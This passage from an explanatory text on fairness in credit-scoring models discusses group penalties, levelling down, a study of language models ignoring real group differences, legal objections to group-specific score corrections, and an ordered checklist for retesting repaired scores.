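Berk and colleagues' group penalty has the opposite weakness. Positive and negative differences cancel before squaring, so the penalty doesn't flatten correct scores, but it is also zero for the compressed model.

Flattening both groups' scores is an example of what *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down, which makes the better-off group worse off without helping the disadvantaged one.

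Language models can similarly fail to recognize when groups should be treated differently. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to test for this fault and put them to ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones.

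The researchers then tried four prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias. In nearly every case, the prompts made the models worse at recognizing real differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

These models ignored real differences *between* groups, rather than differences *within* a group as in stereotypical judgement. A classifier with the same fault would give the third group the same scores as group A. The third group's spread would be right, but its level would be 0.15 too high. A repair that rewards a model for making fewer distinctions can cause either fault.

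### Objections to group-specific adjustment

Adding 0.15 to the score of everyone in group B treats people differently because of their group, which can be disparate treatment even if it makes the scores correct. Franks and Miroshnikov point out that US credit law bars lenders from using characteristics such as race or gender in lending decisions. Lenders often don't have this information anyway. They must also tell applicants which factors led to a rejection, and transforming the scores makes that harder.

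Franks and Miroshnikov's method doesn't need the group label when it scores an applicant. It subtracts a weighted combination of functions of the applicant's features from the original score. To choose the weights, the developer uses past data that includes group labels, or estimates of them, and minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on differences between the groups' score distributions. The method can change one group's scores relative to the other's only through features that differ between the groups, so it relies on proxies for group membership. The penalty also treats real differences between the groups as bias.

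Affirmative information doesn't avoid the legal problem either, at least as Reich tested it. The lender in her test used one model for less-educated applicants and another for everyone else. Education isn't a protected characteristic in US credit law, but using separate models by race would be much harder to defend. Some of the extra data, such as family structure, also comes close to marital status, which the law does protect. A safer version would collect more evidence on any applicant whose file contains little information.

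Correcting scores by group also has practical problems. A correction fitted to each group separately can be wrong for people who belong to two groups, and it goes out of date when the model changes. If a supplier fixes the shift in an update, a bank that still adds 0.15 to group B's scores will start to favor group B.

### The order for retesting

After any repair, the auditor should test the scores again on cases that played no part in fitting the correction. The order below works well because each test can find damage that the earlier ones miss:

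1. Level: compare the groups' average scores on matched cases, or compare each group's average with its outcome rate. If a developer stretches the shifted and compressed model's scores but forgets to move them, group B is still 0.15 too low.
2. Spread: compute the spread ratio and the share of scores in a narrow band. If the developer moves that model's scores but forgets to stretch them, the averages match but the ratio is still 0.1.
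3. Order within the group: compute the AUC in each group, and the slope of score on evidence. The barycenter method applied to the flat model passes the first two tests, but group B's AUC is still 0.5.
4. Calibration: compare scores with outcome rates in narrow bins within each group. Stretching the payment-record scores to 0.72 and 0.28 leaves the AUC at 0.60, so only this test shows that the stretch made the scores overconfident.
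5. Decisions at the threshold in use: compare acceptance rates and error rates between groups. Suppose a bank had lowered group B's threshold to 0.35 to make up for the shifted model. If it then corrects the scores but keeps the old threshold, it will lend to 300 people in group B and only 200 in group A, although every score is now right.
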